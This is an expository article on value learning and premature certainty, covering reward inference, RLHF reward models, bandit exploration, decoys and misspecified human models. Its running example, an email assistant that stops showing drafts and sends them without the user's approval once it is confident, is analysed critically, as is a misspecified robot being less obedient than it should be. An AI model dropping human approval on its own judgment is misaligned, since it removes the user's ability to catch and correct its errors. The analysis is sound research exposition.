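# Premature certainty about human values in learning agents

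## What value learning is, and what it means to be certain too early

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines can work out what people want from evidence such as their choices or corrections. The alternative is for a programmer to write the goal down in advance, but for many goals that people care about, nobody knows how to do this completely. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) connects the field with three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 2019: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is at first uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

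A *value learner* is a system that infers what people want and acts on those inferences. It should become more certain as evidence comes in, but it can become more certain than the evidence warrants. Defining exactly when this has happened requires some vocabulary, starting with terms for how a machine represents what a person wants.

### From behaviour to a reward function

The usual representation of a person's values is a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or answer a number for how much the person wants it. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) define it over a robot's entire course of action; for a writing assistant, the outcomes would be drafts. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead uses observed behaviour to infer the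 reward function that would explain it.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and found that many reward functions could make it so, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward function that gives every outcome the same value makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among the candidates, they used a heuristic that favours the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin.

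People do not behave optimally, of course, and as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recounts, the field soon moved to a person who chooses well on the whole but makes mistakes. This is the *noisily rational* human:

P(choice) ∝ exp(value / β)

To use the formula, the learner takes the exponential for every option open to the person and divides each by the total. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, explain the parameter β by its extremes. With β near zero the person always picks the best option, and with a very large β she picks at random. Take two drafts whose values to her differ by one unit. She picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, 98% of the time if β is 0.25, and 56% of the time if β is 4. (Jeon and colleagues multiply by β instead of dividing, so in their notation a large β means a careful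 chooser.)

β also fixes how much a single choice counts as evidence. Suppose the learner wonders whether draft A is one unit better than draft B or one unit worse, and the user picks A. Her choice multiplies the odds on "better" by exp(2 × ½ / β), which is to say exp(1/β): about 2.7 if β is 1, and about 55 if β is 0.25. A learner that takes its user for a very careful chooser can make up its mind after one click.

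The formula is an example of a *human model*, the learner's assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on her values. One reason to use it is that Jeon and colleagues derive it as the least committal (maximum-entropy) description of someone who on average gets within a fixed margin of the best option. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that it is not the only candidate. Random-utility models, which marketing researchers use widely, assume that people maximise a value that varies randomly, and these models are also intuitively plausible.

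A human model lets the learner apply Bayes' theorem. The learner starts with a *prior*, the probability it assigns to each candidate reward function before seeing any evidence. The human model gives the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed choice if a given candidate were the true reward function. For each candidate, the learner multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, its probabilities after seeing the evidence. When there are only two candidates, odds are easier to use, because the new odds equal the old odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods.

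Jeon and colleagues show that this approach covers demonstrations, comparisons, and even a person reaching for the off switch. She could have let the robot carry on, so the robot can treat her action as a choice of stopping over continuing, and lower its estimate of how good its next action would have been.

In practice, computing the full posterior often takes too much computation, and many systems keep only the single best-fitting reward function. Bajgar and colleagues give two reasons to worry about this, neither of which is visible in a single best fit. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations, and real demonstrations are limited.

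The best-known application is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers use to make language models more helpful and safer. The procedure, as *RewardUQ* (2026) sets it out, has two stages. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and a network called the *reward model* learns to score answers so that the scores account for the marks. The language model then trains to produce answers that score highly. The link between scores and marks is the Bradley–Terry formula:

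P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 90%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies the formula as the noisily rational model restricted to pairs, and β is 1 in this version. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The standard reward model outputs one score per answer, with no margin of error to reflect that it was trained on a finite set of comparisons. Measurement is needed to tell whether its percentages match how often people actually prefer an answer.

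### Learning from one's own actions

So far, the evidence has arrived regardless of what the learner does, but a deployed assistant's actions partly determine what it sees. The simplest model of this is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. In the version in *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), the learner picks one of two arms in every round and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but never finds out what reward the other arm would have given.

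Each pull therefore earns something now (exploiting) and yields information for later (exploring), but the best option for one is often not the best for the other. This conflict arises because, as Foster and Rakhlin (2023) write in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, "there is no way to learn about the options one does not try."

The standard measure of success is *regret*, the shortfall against someone who had known the best arm from the start. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) defines it after T rounds as

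R(T) = T μ* − (μ of the arm pulled in round 1 + … + μ of the arm pulled in round T)

where μ is an arm's average payoff and μ* is the best arm's. Suppose warm drafts please a user eight times in ten and curt drafts five times in ten. An assistant that writes only curt drafts loses 0.3 per draft, so its regret is 30 after a hundred drafts and 300 after a thousand. Regret has to grow somewhat, since finding the better arm takes some bad pulls, but in good algorithms it grows only with the logarithm of T. Regret that keeps climbing in a straight line is the mark of a learner that has settled on the wrong arm or never settles at all.

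### An assistant that learns from approvals

For example, an assistant drafts emails and shows each draft to its user, who approves or rejects it before the assistant sends anything. The assistant considers two possibilities, that she cares only about speed or that she also cares about tone. It assumes that a user who cares only about speed approves 90% of drafts and that one who also cares about tone approves 30%. Once it is 97.5% sure that she cares only about speed, it stops showing her drafts and sends them without her approval.

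These rates fit the noisily rational model. Jeon and colleagues treat approval as a choice between what the robot did and what the person had expected of it. With β at 1, a 90% approval rate means the draft is worth about 2.2 units more to her than the alternative, and a 30% rate means it is worth about 0.85 units less.

The assistant starts with even odds that the user cares only about speed. An approval is three times as likely from a speed-only user as from one who cares about tone (90% against 30%), so it triples those odds. A rejection is seven times as likely from a user who cares about tone (70% against 10%), so it divides them by seven. Being 97.5% sure means having odds of 39 to 1. Successive approvals take the odds to 3, 9, 27 and 81, so four in a row are enough. After one early rejection, the assistant needs six approvals, which bring the odds to about 104 to 1. If the user does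 care only about speed, the assistant stops asking after five or six drafts on average.

### Noise and ignorance

Two kinds of uncertainty keep the assistant from predicting the user's next verdict. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the thing itself, and *epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more information could in principle remove. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the first with whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and the second with whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person may be at fifty-fifty on both questions, but she can look up the word in a dictionary, while nothing she could look up would tell her how the coin will land.

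The assistant has both kinds of uncertainty, which can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. At even odds it expects an approval with probability 60%, which is 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the verdict. If someone told it which kind of user it had, 0.68 bits would remain on average. So about 0.3 bits are ignorance about the user, and the rest is noise in how people approve drafts. *RewardUQ* divides the uncertainty of reward models in the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, all the noise is in the comparisons, and any doubt about the reward function itself comes from too little data.

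After hundreds of drafts, the assistant will have almost no ignorance left of what a user cares about, but the noise in her approvals will remain. For a user who cares mostly about tone, this noise leaves 0.88 bits of permanent uncertainty about whether she will approve the next draft. A learner that mistakes the noise for ignorance will never stop asking questions. The opposite mistake, attributing ignorance to noise, leaves it no reason to ask any.

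### Why four emails can be enough

If the assistant's assumptions are right, it will rarely misjudge a user who cares about tone, even though four approvals seem like too little evidence to justify never asking again. The proof takes only a few lines.

Suppose the user is tone-minded. She approves a draft with probability 0.3, which triples the odds on the wrong account, and rejects it with probability 0.7, which divides them by seven. The average multiplier is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the odds behave like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and plays a fair game. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) give the general result in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that a likelihood ratio of this sort is always a fair game (a martingale) when the hypothesis in its denominator is true.

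Suppose the gambler stops as soon as he holds 39 coins. Stopping does not change the average in a fair game, so his expected capital after any number of rounds is still one coin. Let p be the probability that he has reached 39 coins by then. Those cases contribute at least 39p to the average, and the other cases contribute at least zero. So 39p ≤ 1, and p is at most 1/39, or about 2.6%. This is *Ville's inequality*, and it holds however long the assistant keeps showing drafts. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a player who tries to keep betting until he has won the casino's whole capital will seldom succeed.

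The true probability in the example is lower, about 1.3%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Ly and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such gaps exactly, and here the whole gap arises because the odds overshoot 39 instead of landing on it. They jump from 27 to 81, or reach 104 on a path that includes a rejection. On average they are near 78 when the assistant stops, which makes the chance of error about 1 in 78. The gap is often smaller. In one of the paper's examples, the bound is 5% and the true rate over 50 observations is 3.5%.

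For a Bayesian, it does no harm that the assistant checks the odds after every draft and stops as soon as they are favourable. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) explains that the posterior depends on the verdicts the assistant has seen and is the same no matter why it stopped. Early confidence is therefore not in itself an error. A learner with sharply different hypotheses and a correct human model *should* be nearly sure after a handful of observations.

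### Three routes to premature certainty

*Premature certainty* means being more confident in one account of a person's values than the evidence supports, and acting on that confidence. It does not matter how quickly the learner became confident. This can happen in three ways: the learner stops collecting evidence that could correct it, misreads the evidence it gets, or treats a question as settled when the evidence leaves it open.

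The email assistant is designed to stop collecting evidence. Of a thousand tone-minded users, it will misjudge about thirteen, who can then no longer reject drafts because it has stopped showing them any. If it had kept asking, four or five more drafts would typically have brought the odds from 81 to 1 back to even. Instead it keeps sending emails, seven in ten of which the user would have rejected, and its regret grows linearly. Four approvals justify 98.8% confidence, but a learner that will never check again acts as if it had 100%. Stopping may still be sensible if reading drafts is tedious and a curt email does little harm, but the posterior alone does not justify it.

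Misreading is harder for the learner to notice. The 90% and 30% are assumptions, and each approval triples the learner's odds even if they are wrong, for example because the user skims her drafts and approves nearly all of them. This is called *misspecification*, meaning that the truth lies outside everything the learner's model allows for. The 1/39 bound then no longer holds. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024), which traces bounds of this type to work from the 1960s, calls them "obviously invalid" when the model of the data is wrong. Rejecting one hypothesis establishes the other only if one of the two is true.

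Milli and colleagues warn that a wrong model of what people care about, or of how they behave, can make a robot overconfident and less obedient than it should be. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that overestimating how rational people are is especially harmful to reward inference. This fits the arithmetic of β above, where each of the chooser's mistakes shifts the odds further if the learner believes she is more careful. The learner's confidence can't be used to detect the error, since a model can be entirely certain of a wrong prediction, as *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out. An assistant that reads too much into four approvals also stops asking, so it misses the rejections that might have exposed its mistake.

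Some questions cannot be answered by any amount of a given kind of evidence. Suppose every email so far has been a scheduling note to a colleague, and the assistant has to infer whether its user likes letters of condolence to be warm. If she would approve the same scheduling notes whether or not she likes warm condolence letters, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and a correct posterior stays at the prior however many notes the assistant sees. The learner goes wrong when something other than evidence closes the question. For instance, it may keep only one best-fitting reward function, or break the tie by a rule like Ng and Russell's and then treat the result as if the evidence had favored it.

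Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, complicates the division between noise and ignorance by proving that some ignorance survives any amount of the same kind of data but disappears with a single observation of a different kind. He therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same evidence would remove from ignorance that only evidence from elsewhere would remove. Some cases fall in between, because the informative observations do appear in the usual data, but rarely. If one email in a thousand were a letter of condolence, Young's bound for a simple two-hypothesis case implies that at least a quarter of the original uncertainty about such letters would remain after 500 emails, however sure the assistant had become about everything else.

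## Proofs about learners that stop testing alternatives, and the case for optimism

A learner with a correct model can still settle on the wrong option, because its own choices determine what it sees. Most proofs of this are about bandits. The main remedy in that literature is *optimism*, which means treating uncertain options as possibly good so that the learner keeps trying them.

### The greedy rule

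In the earlier example, warm drafts please the user eight times in ten and curt drafts five times in ten. The assistant doesn't know these rates. It tries each style once, then always uses whichever has the higher average so far. This is the *greedy* rule, which always exploits and never explores on purpose.

The warm trial fails with probability 0.2 and the curt trial succeeds with probability 0.5. So with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, the assistant begins with an average of 0 for warm drafts and 1 for curt ones. The curt average will sink towards 0.5, but it can't reach 0, and the warm average can't rise because the assistant never writes another warm draft. It loses 0.3 per draft for good. (If both trials fail and the assistant breaks ties with a coin, it sticks with whichever style succeeds first. That is the curt one 38% of the time, which adds nearly four percentage points to the 10%.)

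A style that succeeds 80% of the time fails on its first trial one time in five. After that failure, the greedy rule never tries the style again, even though the assistant has not misread anything.

More trials at the start help less than one might expect. With five trials of each style, the chance that every warm trial fails and some curt trial succeeds is only 0.03%, but the greedy rule can go wrong even when some warm trials succeed. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a model of shoppers who read all earlier reviews and each pick the product that looks best, so that together they act like a greedy learner. In the proof, the better option happens to do badly in its early trials and, independently, the worse option's average never falls below a level somewhat higher than the better option's early average.

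For the email user, the chance of at most one success in five warm trials is 0.7%, and the chance that the curt average never drops below one third is 38%. The chance of both is about 0.26%, eight times the figure for five straight failures. If warm drafts pleased her 55% of the time instead of 80%, that chance would be 5%. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, in general, when the options differ by less than about 1/√N after N trials each, the failure probability is at least of order 1/√N.

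### Why an optimal learner may stop learning

The greedy rule ignores the value of information, but even a learner that weighs that value perfectly can stop testing alternatives too soon. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) traces this finding to the economist Michael Rothschild, who showed in 1974 that a seller following the best possible pricing policy does not, in general, eventually learn how customers respond to prices. Rothschild's seller chose from a finite list of prices, and in 1984 Andrew McLennan found the same result for a seller free to set any price in a range. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extended the result to a general class of bandit problems.

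All these results assume that the learner *discounts* the future, so that a reward t rounds from now counts γᵗ as much as the same reward now, for some γ below 1. In a discounted bandit with independent arms, the optimal policy is to pull the arm with the highest *Gittins index*. An arm's index is the guaranteed reward per round that would make the learner indifferent between taking that reward forever and continuing to pull the arm, with the option to switch to the guaranteed reward later.

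A small example shows how the optimal policy can stop learning. The assistant knows that curt drafts please the user half the time, and it gives even odds to warm drafts pleasing her 80% or 20% of the time. Each success with a warm draft multiplies the odds on 80% by four, and each failure divides them by four. If γ is 0.9, all future drafts together count for about as much as ten drafts today. The optimal policy is then to write warm drafts until failures outnumber successes by two, when the odds are 16 to 1 against the 80% rate. At that point, the expected loss from another warm draft exceeds the expected discounted gain from what it might reveal. The assistant switches to curt drafts, which provide no evidence about warm ones, so it never switches back.

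If warm drafts do please her 80% of the time, this happens with probability (0.2/0.8)², or 1 in 16. With γ at 0.99, the assistant gives up only when failures lead by three, and the probability is 1 in 64. The probability falls as γ rises but stays above zero for every γ below 1. Gutin and Farias (2016) state the general result in *Optimistic Gittins Indices* that, for any fixed discount factor, there is a two-armed bandit on which the Gittins policy's regret grows linearly.

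Without discounting, the learner no longer has a reason to stop testing. A gain of 0.3 per draft that lasts forever outweighs any finite loss from testing, so even a small chance that warm drafts are better justifies another trial. Gutin and Farias therefore let the discount factor rise towards 1, roughly as 1 − 1/t after t rounds. One version of this policy has average regret of at most order (log T)³.

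Whether stopping is a mistake depends on whose discount factor is used to judge it. An assistant that cares only about the next ten drafts or so is right to accept a 1 in 16 chance of abandoning the better style, but a user who will work with it for years is unlikely to agree. She may be able to avoid this with little loss in performance. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, found that there are policies arbitrarily close to optimal that always let the learner find out everything the data could reveal. Other policies just as close to optimal behave very differently in the long run, so near-optimal performance alone doesn't show that a learner will keep learning.

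### Decoys

The greedy rule sometimes works. If the assistant knew that the two success rates add up to 1.3, then once it learned that curt drafts succeed 50% of the time, it could infer that warm drafts succeed 80% of the time. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when this kind of prior knowledge is enough.

Their learner has a finite list of candidate reward functions, and the true one, f*, is on the list. After one trial of each arm, it finds the candidate that fits all the payoffs so far with the smallest squared error, pulls the arm that this candidate rates highest, and repeats. What matters is whether the list contains a *decoy*. This is a wrong candidate, f_dec, whose favourite arm pays on average exactly what f_dec predicts, even though another arm would pay more:

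f_dec(a_dec) = f*(a_dec) < f*(a*)

Here a_dec is the arm that would be best if the decoy were true, and a* is the arm that is actually best. For the email assistant, "warm 0.3, curt 0.5" is a decoy. An assistant that accepts it writes curt drafts, which please the user half the time, as predicted. The decoy is wrong only about warm drafts, so the results of curt drafts can never refute it.

Slivkins and colleagues call a problem *self-identifiable* if knowing the true average payoff of any inferior arm is enough to tell that the arm is inferior. A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. They prove that the greedy rule succeeds if and only if the problem is self-identifiable. In that case, its regret grows only logarithmically, whatever data it starts from.

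The proof of success considers a learner that keeps pulling an inferior arm. The arm's average reward approaches its true value, so candidates that predict a different value fit the data worse over time, until the learner drops them. The remaining candidates are right about this arm. Since none of them is a decoy, none rates the arm best, and the learner switches to another arm. With K arms, the regret after t rounds, not counting the initial trials, is at most of order (K/Γ)² log t, where Γ is the smallest non-zero difference, on any arm, between the true function and another candidate.

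When there is a decoy, the greedy rule falls for it if two things happen. The single trial of every other arm has to land close to the decoy's prediction, and the running average of the decoy's favourite arm has to stay close to its true value forever. The decoy then fits best in every round, so the learner never leaves its favourite arm. These events are independent and each has a positive probability, so the learner gets stuck with a probability of at least

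e^(−cK/Γ²)

where Γ now measures the distance between the decoy and the other candidates, and c is a constant that the authors do not work out. The expected regret is at least this probability, times the payoff lost per round, times the number of rounds after the initial trials.

The bound can be extremely small. With two arms and candidates 0.1 apart, for example, K/Γ² is 200. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge this and name larger guaranteed failure probabilities as a goal for further work. Their theorem proves that a trap exists, but the probability of falling into it has to be worked out for each case. For the two writing styles, it was at least 10%.

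Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all instances of three standard kinds of bandit: those where payoffs are linear in an arm's features, those where similar arms have similar payoffs, and those where payoffs follow a polynomial. In a linear example, a user gives warmth a weight of 0.6 and brevity a weight of 0.2, and a draft gains each weight if it has that quality and loses it otherwise. A warm, short draft is best and scores 0.8, while a warm, long one scores 0.4. Suppose the assistant believes instead that she gives warmth 0.2 and *length* 0.2. It will write warm, long drafts and expect them to score 0.4, which they do. The assistant is right that she likes warmth and wrong that she prefers long drafts, but its results match its expectations.

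Variety in the tasks can remove the decoys. In a *contextual* bandit, the learner sees a description of the situation before it chooses. If payoffs are linear in the features described and the situations vary enough, even a greedy learner's choices cover enough combinations of features to determine every weight. Very small variations can be enough. This is encouraging for assistants that handle many kinds of request, but it relies on linearity, which lets the learner apply what it learns in one situation to every other. If the learner may assume only that similar situations have similar payoffs, decoys are again typical.

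The greedy rule succeeds under self-identifiability, but Slivkins and colleagues show that so would any algorithm that avoids arms it has already identified as inferior. A seller studied by Harrison and colleagues violates this condition by hedging. The seller considers two accounts of demand, in which the fraction of customers who buy at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of 1, half the customers would buy under either account.

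The seller always sets the price with the highest expected revenue on the next sale. When it gives the second account a probability of exactly two thirds, that price is 1. Both accounts predict the same sales at that price, so the seller learns nothing from them and stays at two thirds forever, losing 6% or 8% of the achievable revenue depending on which account is true. No decoy is involved, since 1 is not the best price under either account. A greedy learner that acted on the single best-fitting account would charge 0.78 or 1.33, where the predictions differ, and would find out which account was right. So a learner that keeps a full posterior and remains unsure can still stop learning if it chooses its actions by averaging over that posterior.

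### Correct priors and mild optimism

Banihashem and colleagues prove a starker result about Bayesian learners whose prior is exactly right. Suppose the assistant knows how tastes vary across its users, with curt drafts pleasing them 60% of the time on average and warm drafts 50%. For each user, it writes in the style with the higher expected success rate given her verdicts so far. The theorem implies that for at least 10% of users it never writes a warm draft. In general, the probability of never trying the less promising option is at least the difference between the two options' average success rates under the prior.

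The proof uses a fair game, like the one that bounded the email assistant's error. The expected advantage of curt over warm drafts, given the evidence so far, starts at 0.1 and goes up or down with each verdict, but on average it doesn't change. The assistant first switches to warm drafts when this advantage reaches zero or less. If the game stops there, the average over all users is still 0.1. The advantage is at most zero for users for whom the assistant switches and at most one for the rest, so the assistant never switches for at least 10% of users. Some of these users would have preferred warm drafts. If the prior gives at least some minimum density to every combination of rates, the expected regret grows linearly.

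An obvious response is to give uncertain options some benefit of the doubt. Banihashem and colleagues analyse learners that rate each arm somewhere within a confidence interval,

average ± √(η / n)

where n is the number of times anyone has tried the arm and η sets the width. The interval contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2η), so an η of about 1.84 gives the familiar 95%. A learner may use the top of the interval (optimism), the bottom (pessimism), or anything in between. As long as η stays fixed, the learner never tries the better arm again with a probability that shrinks exponentially in η but does not depend on how long it goes on. An assistant that gives every style the benefit of a 95% interval therefore still has linear regret.

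Pessimism does not help in this setting. It lowers the estimates most for the arms tried least, which makes the learner even less likely to return to them. The paper's lower bound on the failure probability is the same as for the greedy rule, whatever the degree of pessimism.

Strong optimism works even when only some decision-makers have it. If a fraction q of shoppers are optimists and the rest can see the optimists' results, the optimists try the better product often enough for the others to follow. The loss incurred during this learning grows in proportion to 1/q, but a small share of strong optimists is enough over a long enough period.

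### Upper confidence bounds

The standard optimistic algorithm, UCB1, uses the top of the interval and lets η grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds T. In each round, the learner computes

index = average + √(η / n), with η of order log T

for each arm, pulls the arm with the highest index, and updates that arm's average and count. The added term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as trials of the arm accumulate.

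In the case that trapped the greedy assistant, a warm draft has failed once and a curt draft has succeeded once. Over a thousand drafts, with η set to log 1000 ≈ 6.9, the warm index is 0 + 2.63 and the curt index is 1 + 2.63, so the assistant writes another curt draft. Even if every curt draft succeeds, the curt index falls to 2.86 after two trials and 2.52 after three, which is below the warm index of 2.63. The assistant therefore tries a warm draft again after at most two more curt ones.

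The same mechanism works against any decoy in an ordinary bandit. While the learner pulls the arm that is best under the decoy, that arm's bonus shrinks and its index approaches its true average. The truly best arm keeps its bonus while it is neglected, so with high probability its index stays above its own, higher true average. The first arm therefore can't keep the highest index indefinitely. A fixed η fails because it leaves a constant probability that the best arm's upper bound lies below its true average, and that risk is too high over a long run.

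If the averages stay near the true rates, the assistant writes about 46 curt drafts in a thousand, for a regret of about 14, against 300 for an assistant stuck on curt drafts. Banihashem and colleagues give the general guarantee for UCB1, where Δ is the difference between the two arms' averages:

R(T) ≤ O(min(1/Δ, √T) · log T)

Little improvement on this is possible. Gutin and Farias cite a lower bound by Lai and Robbins on the expected number of successes lost by any algorithm that does well on every bandit of a given kind. For success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, the bound is about 1.34 × log T in the long run, or roughly 9 lost successes at a thousand drafts. To be safe from decoys, a learner has to keep occasionally trying options that look worse, at a rate that falls but never reaches zero.

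### Thompson sampling and the weight of the prior

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, explores through randomness instead of a bonus. In each round, the learner draws one candidate reward function from its posterior, takes the action that would be best if that candidate were true, and updates the posterior on the result. It therefore chooses each action with the probability that the action is best, given the evidence so far. For ordinary bandits, its regret guarantee is of the same order as UCB1's.

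An assistant starts with a uniform prior over the success rates of warm and curt drafts. After one warm draft fails and one curt draft succeeds, it assigns a probability of 1/6 to warm drafts being better, and it makes its next draft warm with that same probability. The greedy rule would always choose a curt draft at this point.

Such a learner does not stay with a decoy for long, because evidence from the action that the decoy rates best can't favour the decoy over the truth. The decoy "warm 0.3, curt 0.5" and the truth "warm 0.8, curt 0.5" predict the same verdicts on curt drafts, so writing curt drafts leaves the odds between them unchanged. If these are the only two candidates and the true one has a probability of 1%, the assistant has a 1% chance of writing a warm draft each round until it writes one, and on average the verdicts on warm drafts favour the truth.

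Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, prove a related property of p, the posterior probability of the truth. The expected next value of 1/p equals its current value, so Ville's inequality limits the chance that p ever becomes very small. If p starts at 50%, the chance that it ever drops to 0.5% is at most 1%. If the prior gives the truth no weight, the model is misspecified and Thompson sampling loses this protection.

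Regret also depends on the prior probability p that the learner gives the true model. Liu and Li study the simplest case, with two actions and two candidate models. When p is small, the worst-case regret is of order √(T/p), so lowering p from 50% to 1% multiplies it by about seven. When p is close to 1, the worst-case regret is of order √((1 − p)T). They prove matching lower bounds, so a better analysis could not remove the dependence on p.

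Their hard example for a poor prior is a decoy. One action yields a reward half the time under both models, so taking it doesn't help the learner tell them apart. The other yields a reward slightly more often than that under the true model and slightly less often under the false one. A learner that starts out believing the false model mostly takes the uninformative action, and at first it tries the informative one only about once every 1/p rounds.

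This affects people unequally when a value learner takes its prior from the population. The assistant starts with a high p for a user with common tastes, who therefore gets good drafts early. A user whose tastes one person in a hundred shares has to wait for the assistant to try something to which it assigns a low probability of pleasing her.

### From bandits to people's values

A bandit algorithm observes its reward, but a value learner sees only how a user reacts. If her approvals rise and fall with how much she values a draft, the results carry over with approval as the reward. If she approves whatever she skims, an optimistic learner will find the style that wins the most approvals, which may not be the one that serves her best. Slivkins and colleagues extend their theorem to learners that receive other feedback alongside the reward, but explicitly exclude feedback without the reward.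 In that setting, two accounts of a person's values might predict the same reactions to every option, and no amount of exploration would distinguish them.

The email assistant that stops showing its drafts receives no reactions, so to discover a mistake it has to show some drafts even when it is nearly sure it doesn't need to. If it showed one draft in twenty, it would need about 85 emails to collect the four or five verdicts that typically bring its odds about a misjudged user back to even. If it showed drafts with a probability equal to its remaining doubt, much like Thompson sampling, it would start by showing only one in 82.

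Bandit theory also adds up everyone's losses as if they were interchangeable. Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration can be wasteful and risky for the current user, and arguably unfair, since the benefits go mainly to future users. When a personal assistant explores, the user who gets a bad draft also gets the better drafts later. For a system that serves millions, the result about a small share of optimists suggests that a developer could limit exploration to a few conversations, but the people in them would bear the losses for everyone else.

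The assumption that every mistake is small and temporary transfers worst. In the standard model, a bad pull loses at most one unit of reward, and the next round offers the same arms with the same payoffs. But a curt email might lose the user a client. If each curt draft carried a 1% chance of this, the 46 curt drafts that UCB1 writes in a thousand would together carry a 37% chance. A regret of 0.3 per draft doesn't include this risk. Optimism makes the problem worse because it favours the options the learner knows least about, which may include the most harmful ones. A pessimistic learner would avoid them, but it would also be at least as likely as a greedy one to stick with the wrong style.

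A value learner has one advantage over a bandit, which can learn about an arm only by pulling it. An assistant can show the user a warm draft and a curt one and ask which she prefers before it sends anything. This takes some of her attention but puts no client at risk, so the assistant can be optimistic about which drafts to show while being careful about which to send. How much it learns depends on what she can judge in advance. She can tell whether she likes a draft's tone, but she may not know how the client will take it.

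## Proofs about learners that misread their evidence, and the case for tempering

Thompson sampling escapes decoys only if the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. If it isn't, more evidence can make the learner more certain of something false, and exploration doesn't reliably help. *Tempering*, a remedy from statistics, gives each piece of evidence less than full weight, so the posterior narrows more slowly.

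### Certainty about the nearest wrong hypothesis

Suppose the email assistant's user cares about tone but approves 70% of her drafts because she skims them. The assistant still expects an approval rate of 90% from a user who cares only about speed and 30% from one who also cares about tone, neither of which matches hers.

Each approval adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10 to the logarithm of the odds on "speed only", and each rejection subtracts ln 7 ≈ 1.95. The average change per draft is

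0.7 × 1.10 − 0.3 × 1.95 ≈ 0.185

Because the log-odds drift upward, they eventually pass any level, so the assistant is certain to reach odds of 39 to 1 on the wrong account and stop showing drafts. This takes about 23 drafts on average, but half the time it happens by the ninth. For a tone-minded user who reads carefully, the chance of this mistake was 1.3%. If the assistant kept showing drafts to the skimming user, the odds on the wrong account would typically reach about a hundred million to one after a hundred drafts.

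The general result is due to Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. It relies on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far a predicted distribution Q is from the true distribution P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

This is how much one observation from P raises, on average, the log-odds of P over Q. The skimming user's verdicts are 0.154 away from the speed-only account and 0.339 away from the tone account. The difference is the drift of 0.185.

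Berk showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a set of hypotheses, and *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains how this set relates to the smallest KL divergence from the truth. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives a version for a finite list of candidates. If each has a positive prior probability and a finite divergence from the truth, and one is closer to the truth than all the others, then the posterior concentrates on that one, even if it is still far from the truth. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) describes the theorem as central to the economics of learning.

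Two candidates can also be equally close. For the email assistant this happens at an approval rate of about 64%, where the drift is zero. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges within the final set, and the assistant's posterior does the same. If the assistant kept showing drafts, it would alternate forever between being nearly sure of one account and nearly sure of the other.

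When a user approves fewer than 64% of drafts, the evidence on average favours the tone account, so an assistant that kept showing drafts would eventually get the user right. But this one stops once the odds reach 39 to 1, and a chance run of approvals can take it to those odds for the wrong account first. This happens with 63% of users who care about tone and approve 60% of drafts, 19% of those who approve half, and 5.5% of those who approve 40%. So a user who skims only some of her drafts is also at considerable risk.

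Comparing the favoured candidate with the data would reveal the problem. The posterior can't reveal it because it only compares the candidates with one another. A speed-only user should approve about 45 drafts in 50, and the chance that she approves 35 or fewer is below 1 in 10,000. A developer who saw this mismatch could add a third candidate, a user who cares about tone but skims. If this candidate starts with the same prior probability as "speed only", Ville's inequality again limits the chance of wrong certainty to 1 in 39. But somebody has to think of skimming, and the assistant usually stops long before the fiftieth draft.

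The closest candidate may also be a poor guide to action. KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence, here the user's verdicts. "Speed only" predicts those verdicts better than the tone account does, but an assistant that acts on it writes emails the user wouldn't want to send.

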